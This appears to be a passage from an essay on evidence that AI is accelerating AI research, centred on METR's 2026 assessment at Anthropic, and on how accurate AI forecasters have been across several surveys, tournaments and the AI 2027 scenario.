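Models that can't choose a research direction could still speed up research by doing everything else, as Kokotajlo argued in his second objection. METR studied this in 2026 by having staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, work inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing.

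METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says less precisely that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly, which could easily include work that METR couldn't measure.

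The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period already included the first reasoning models, so it wasn't an unusually slow stretch. But different ways of handling the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

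METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no other change of pace. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.)

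AI's share of the acceleration is less certain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. It thinks other factors played a larger role in late 2025, so AI-assisted research can account for only the latest part of the rapid progress since Steinhardt's post. For instance, models had already won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

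Outsiders can't check most of this. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not be stronger than what was published.

Anthropic's estimate had been close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

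The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace of research the company sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

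### How much faster researchers would have to work

A doubling in the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in what researchers get done, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Better algorithms multiply the effect of training compute. On a logarithmic scale, a year's progress is therefore the sum of a contribution $c$ from compute and a contribution $a$ from algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling the total means raising $a$ to $2a+c$, an increase by a factor of

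$$\frac{2a+c}{a}=2+\frac{c}{a}$$

Cotra estimates this at 2.5 to 3, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the speed-up is uncertain and may not all come from AI. Crox graded her 2020 report using growth rates that would give about 3.2, with algorithms improving threefold a year and effective compute growing 10.7-fold.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experimental compute $K$ matter equally, so research output is proportional to $L^{1/2}K^{1/2}$. Getting two to three times the output from the same compute therefore takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so she settles on about ten times. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would get in each other's way.

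The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Labour would need to increase only about three- to fivefold if its exponent were two thirds, but 8- to 27-fold if it were one third. Anthropic's staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold, which is close to Cotra's figure, but METR's first trial with programmers showed that such impressions can be badly wrong.

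The larger question is whether the process will feed on itself. Suppose the next doubling in ability takes a year and each one after that takes a fraction $r$ of the time before. An unlimited series of doublings would then take

$$1+r+r^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}\ \text{years}$$

With $r=0.7$ the sum is 3.3 years, so progress would keep accelerating until it hit some physical limit. If $r$ is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and AI never takes off in this way, however much it helps with research. We can't tell from a doubled pace today which case applies.

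Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: more capable models do more research work, more work increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the first link, since a moderate gain in ability brought a large gain in useful work. He raises his estimate of the second only slightly. A doubled pace shows that large speed-ups are possible despite limited compute for experiments, but that limit could still become a problem later. As for the third link, some of the recent acceleration came from research becoming easier, for example when reinforcement learning began to produce results. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but he is only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

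Others expect both soon. Cotra says a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version. However, METR's measurements mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and full automation would also require the judgement that models lacked in its November tests.

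The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has tried to turn these arguments into dates with its AI Futures Model. According to METR, one of its researchers published a simplified version in February 2026 that estimates how long it will take until AI can do nearly all AI research. The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizons "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports. Forecasts based on those horizons are sensitive to the doubling time and to how AI performs on tasks longer than anyone has timed.

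The group's earlier dates may be too late. Cotra thinks METR's findings at Anthropic suggest a much faster schedule than the group had projected, and Mowshowitz dates the doubling in the pace of AI research several months earlier than the *AI 2027* scenario does. Naam calculates that the same scenario overestimates the 80% horizon in real work by a factor of more than 100. The scenario could therefore underestimate the overall pace of AI research while greatly overestimating the length of everyday work that a model can finish alone.

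## How accurate the forecasters have been

To measure how accurate AI forecasters are, someone has to collect many predictions in advance and later count both the failures and the successes. Several groups have done this since 2016. Forecasters often revise their dates, as the AI Futures Project did several times in 2026, but a revision alone doesn't show whether they were any good.

### Scoring a forecast

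Forecasters who give a probability for every possible result can misjudge both the result and how confident to be about it. The percentile of the actual result $x$ is $F(x)$, the share of probability the forecaster put on values below $x$. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's results spread evenly over the percentiles, with a tenth below the 10th and a tenth above the 90th. If most results land near the top, the forecaster has been underestimating, and if too many land at both ends, the forecaster's ranges are too narrow.

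A forecaster can be calibrated and still say very little. The log score also rewards precision:

$$S=\ln\frac{p(x)}{u(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability density the forecaster gave to the result, and $u(x)$ is the density from spreading the probability evenly over all possible values. Suppose a benchmark score can be anything from 0 to 100, and the forecaster spreads all the probability evenly between 40 and 60. A result of 50 gives a score of $\ln 5\approx1.6$. A result of 65 gives a score of minus infinity, because the forecaster had treated it as impossible. A forecaster who spreads the probability evenly from 0 to 100 always scores zero.

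Most people make their forecast ranges too narrow. Carlini (2025) asked readers for 90% ranges on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what percentage of contestants the best AI would beat in a major programming contest. The readers' ranges were so narrow and so different that no answer could fall inside more than half of them, although anyone could have entered 0 to 100. OpenAI's system has since beaten every finalist at a world championship, so ranges that stopped short of 100% now look wrong.

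### MATH and MMLU from 2021 to 2025

The forecasters Steinhardt commissioned through Hypermind in 2021 were far too confident. They expected a score of 12.7% on MATH in June 2022 and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model scored 68%, as Planned Obsolescence recounts. One participant remembered that Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so the software may have caused some of the overconfidence.

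Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023. He slightly overestimated the MATH result, which was 69.6% (the 41st percentile of his forecast), and underestimated the MMLU result, which was 86.4% (the 66th percentile). Two results near the middle are weak evidence that he was well calibrated, because they would also have fallen near the middle if his ranges had been much too wide.

He ranked the groups that had made comparable forecasts:

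1. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself, with Metaculus slightly ahead.
2. AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest run by the Forecasting Research Institute.
3. Superforecasters in the same tournament.
4. Hypermind's forecasters, who missed badly on MMLU again.

The two middle places were provisional because the tournament covered 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. Steinhardt judged its forecasts by comparing them with Metaculus's forecasts for 2024, made a year later. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that MMLU scores would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that they would exceed the experts'.

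Steinhardt also checked the reasoning he had published in advance, in which he listed several ways the MATH score might rise and guessed how much each would add. He had expected only some of them to happen, but most did. He forgot that a larger model would also train on more data, and that a new record-holder can be worse in some respects than the old one. The 2023 record-holder was fine-tuned on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics, compared with 26 billion for Minerva, the earlier one. The largest gain, about 8 points by his estimate, came from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to improve, but mostly through better prompts.

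The outcome of a forecasting question can depend as much on its rules as on the technology. A few weeks after the 2023 deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% on MATH by writing and running small programs. This didn't count under the original rules, because the human contestants had no calculators. Some forecasters hadn't known about this restriction, and Metaculus' version of the question didn't mention it.

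Hypermind's forecast was that models would score just over 50% on MATH in June 2025, but they had already passed that score by June 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group in the tournament had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached in 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
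| MMLU score reached in 2024 | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached in 2024 on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four, as Steinhardt had expected. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions that had resolved, which also covered weapons and climate technology, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

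Both the experts and the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 to 180 million, according to Planned Obsolescence. Epoch AI projected in 2025 that it would cost billions. A reader of the post noticed that the experts had given much higher figures before discussing the question with the superforecasters. The tournament's organisers had wanted to see whether people could persuade each other, and persuasion seems to have made the better-informed group less accurate.

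### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, AI Digest opened a survey about the coming year, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI describes them as mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Quantity | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
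| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

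On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which raised the starting points to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath.

About 78% of all the ranges contained the result, close to the expected 80%. But all the ranges for a question are checked against the same result, so this tests the forecasters on only seven questions, despite the several hundred forecasts.

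Forecasters underestimated Cybench scores for two reasons, judging by the explanations some of them gave. Some relied on a feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected developers to hide high scores on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny, so they may have predicted low published scores despite judging the models' abilities correctly.

The forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because scores usually rise fast in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems held the scores down, since 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's later audit of the benchmark suggests that faulty problems did hold them down.

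The revenue forecast started from $4.7 billion, which was too low because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Growth of 3.4-fold from the correct starting point gives $22 billion, so the old data explain less than half of the error.

AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The forecasters gave a 60% chance for hacking, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings went up. Many forecasters had argued that models couldn't invent truly new threats. OpenAI's threshold also covered models that give substantial help to people with only basic training, and the forecasters hadn't expected models to do that.

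Cotra came third of the 421, despite her errors on benchmarks and revenue.

### How closely events follow AI 2027

A scenario such as *AI 2027* gives one value for each date, without probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration. Its authors measure how fast events are moving through it. If the scenario takes time $t_s$ to reach some value and the real world takes $t_r$, the pace is

$$\text{pace}=\frac{t_s}{t_r}$$

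OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company's value reached $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months instead of two, so its progress was roughly a third as fast as in the scenario.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, with OpenAI at $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a predicted 85%. METR's time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as the project's model predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the project's published curve, which contained an error.

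The 65% depends heavily on how the results are combined. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The 65% comes from averaging by category, a sensible way to keep computing from dominating. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

In the scenario, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. That period starts in January, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those 21 months become 32, which moves the start to December 2027. The same calculation moves the end to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they settled on later dates, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

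The blog Second Thoughts objects that the average hides the most important part of the forecast, how much AI speeds up AI research. That part was well behind the forecast, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point. The scenario's whole account of 2027 depends on this speed-up, so a good score for revenue can't make up for the shortfall.

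By August 2026 the pace had risen to between 70 and 90%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two grades aren't quite comparable, because the update left out some expired predictions, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which had been much too fast, and some computing predictions for late 2025. The largest remaining error was in the forecast of public concern about AI, which had barely changed in the poll used for grading. The scenario's section on mid-2026, in which China merges its AI projects into one national effort, also looked wrong.

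The authors' dates moved later during 2025 and then moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The title of the AI Futures Project's 10 November update (2026) puts the intelligence explosion in 2027 "after all".

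### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra chose five kinds of work and named two tasks for each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing the harder one. The table shows how she scored them on 13 August in Planned Obsolescence.

| Field | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Pokémon, as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Slay the Spire 2, as well as a top player | Not done |
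| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Coherent four-minute film | Close | Ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Game design | Two-hour visual novel of low quality | Probably done | Ten-hour game as good as her favourites | Not done |
| Mathematics | Hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

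Cotra had two AI models, Fable and Sol, do much of the checking. Fable answered that somebody had probably done the birthday party without publishing the fact, while Sol answered that probably nobody had. Cotra agreed with Sol, though she suspected that an agent could do it with a careful enough setup. She was much surer that nobody had done the wedding, because companies have an obvious reason to offer such a service and she would have heard of it.

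Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted, but her probabilities still look accurate. They implied that AI would complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By August, it had completed or probably completed three of the easier ones, was close to completing another, and had achieved one of the harder ones in spirit.

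In March, Cotra raised her January forecast for the end-of-year time horizon from 24 hours to more than 100. METR's November figure was about 40 hours, so her January forecast will be closer than her March one unless a model released in December does much better.

Some of the January forecasts can't be scored until the year is over. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expected the three companies' combined annualized revenue to reach $110 billion in December, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th percentile of $300 billion. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated and a 0.5% chance that people would irrecoverably lose control of AI systems. One year's outcome can't show whether such small probabilities were right.

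### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. The institute compares their answers with those of superforecasters and the public.

The panel has underestimated progress on technical tasks. Its median forecast for hard programming problems by the end of 2030 came true within weeks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the institute asked for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. The experts gave a 60% probability by 2040, and AI did it in 2026. The early result doesn't refute their forecast, but they had spread that 60% over about 15 years.

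In April and May 2026, the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

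The expert panel's forecast for 2026 matches what you get by extrapolating the older, slower trend. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by the end of December. With the 4.3-month doubling time that METR had reported in January, it grows to 5.8 hours. The experts' longer forecast is slower than either trend. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success was 2030, while even the slower trend reaches that level in September 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028.

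Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of experts on the panel who thought that AI in 2040 would most likely rank with inventions like electricity rose from 38% to 53%.

The institute first reported that the panel's average expert gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, pointed out that the experts had answered a different question, which was what share of the panel would pick that scenario as the best match in 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. The institute corrected the wording, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

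### Which things people get wrong

The errors differ by subject. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to predict when AI would reach a long list of milestones. Their forecasts were reasonably well calibrated overall, but language and programming advanced faster than they expected, and games and robotics more slowly. When the survey was repeated in mid-2022, respondents predicted that some tasks were years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do them within months.

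Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar split in a contest that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Of its 111 questions, 69 had resolved. The crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the results as a whole were spread evenly over the crowd's percentiles and it appeared unbiased. Its overestimates were usually large, with more results falling below its 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

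Prieto doubts that all of these questions were about AI progress, since several concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The crowd did only slightly better than chance, with an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Metaculus' generally good record therefore doesn't fully extend to AI.

| Exercise | Underestimated | Overestimated |
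|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2016 | Language, programming | Games, robotics |
| Metaculus tournament, from 2019 | Benchmarks | Computing power, research papers |
| Hypermind contest, for 2022 | MATH, MMLU | |
| Existential risk tournament, 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Olympiad | Green hydrogen, carbon capture |
| AI Digest survey, for 2025 | Cybench, OSWorld, revenue | SWE-bench Verified, public concern |
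| *AI 2027*, for 2025 and 2026 | Revenue, slightly | SWE-bench Verified, valuation, research speed-up, public concern |
| Expert panel, 2025 and 2026 | Programming, time horizons | |

Up to 2023, people tended to underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate most other things. By 2025, however, the people who followed AI most closely were about right on benchmarks and far too low on revenue, though they still expected the public to care more about AI than it did. Real-world effects are therefore harder to forecast than test scores, and the errors go in both directions. Epoch AI thinks one cause is that forecasters do not have as much good data on these effects to extrapolate from.

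### Trends against judgement

In the existential risk tournament, the typical superforecaster or expert did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend rule. These results give some support to Steinhardt's first-order method, but many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which the Forecasting Research Institute says partly explains why the rules did so well. A rule that assumes no change would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark.

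Among the AI forecasts, the clearest failures of judgement were those for Cybench and the panel's date for an eight-hour horizon, where people had no measured reason to expect progress to slow. But extending a trend also failed for revenue, where many forecasters assumed that the two- or threefold growth of earlier years would continue. Forecasters also have to judge how much weight to give a sudden jump. After o3's leap on FrontierMath, the median forecast in the AI Digest survey went from well below the eventual result to somewhat above it. An Epoch researcher who had expected more than 50% attributed the error to the same overreaction, and Cotra's guess of 100 hours may be another example of it.

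### Who chose the questions

Stories about surprised experts could be a product of hindsight, since people retell the forecast that missed MATH by a factor of four and forget the dull ones. The contests protect well against this because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and scored every one that resolved. Many of the contest forecasts also overestimated progress. The existential risk tournament's experts expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

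Questions that ask when something will happen introduce a subtler bias. They close only when AI succeeds, so an early count contains too many cases of fast progress. The Olympiad question entered the 2025 scoring only because AI had already won gold. Cotra's August tally has the same weakness, since AI's success on a task can be counted early but a failure can't be counted until the deadline. Questions with a fixed date, such as those on MATH and MMLU, avoid the problem.

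Question writers tend to pick things that are easy to judge. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The AI Digest survey leaned towards the concerns of people who find *AI 2027* plausible. The *AI 2027* team grades its own predictions.

So far, accuracy on short-range forecasts gives little indication of who is right about the long run. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. In the existential risk tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-term risk. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the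 experts 9%.
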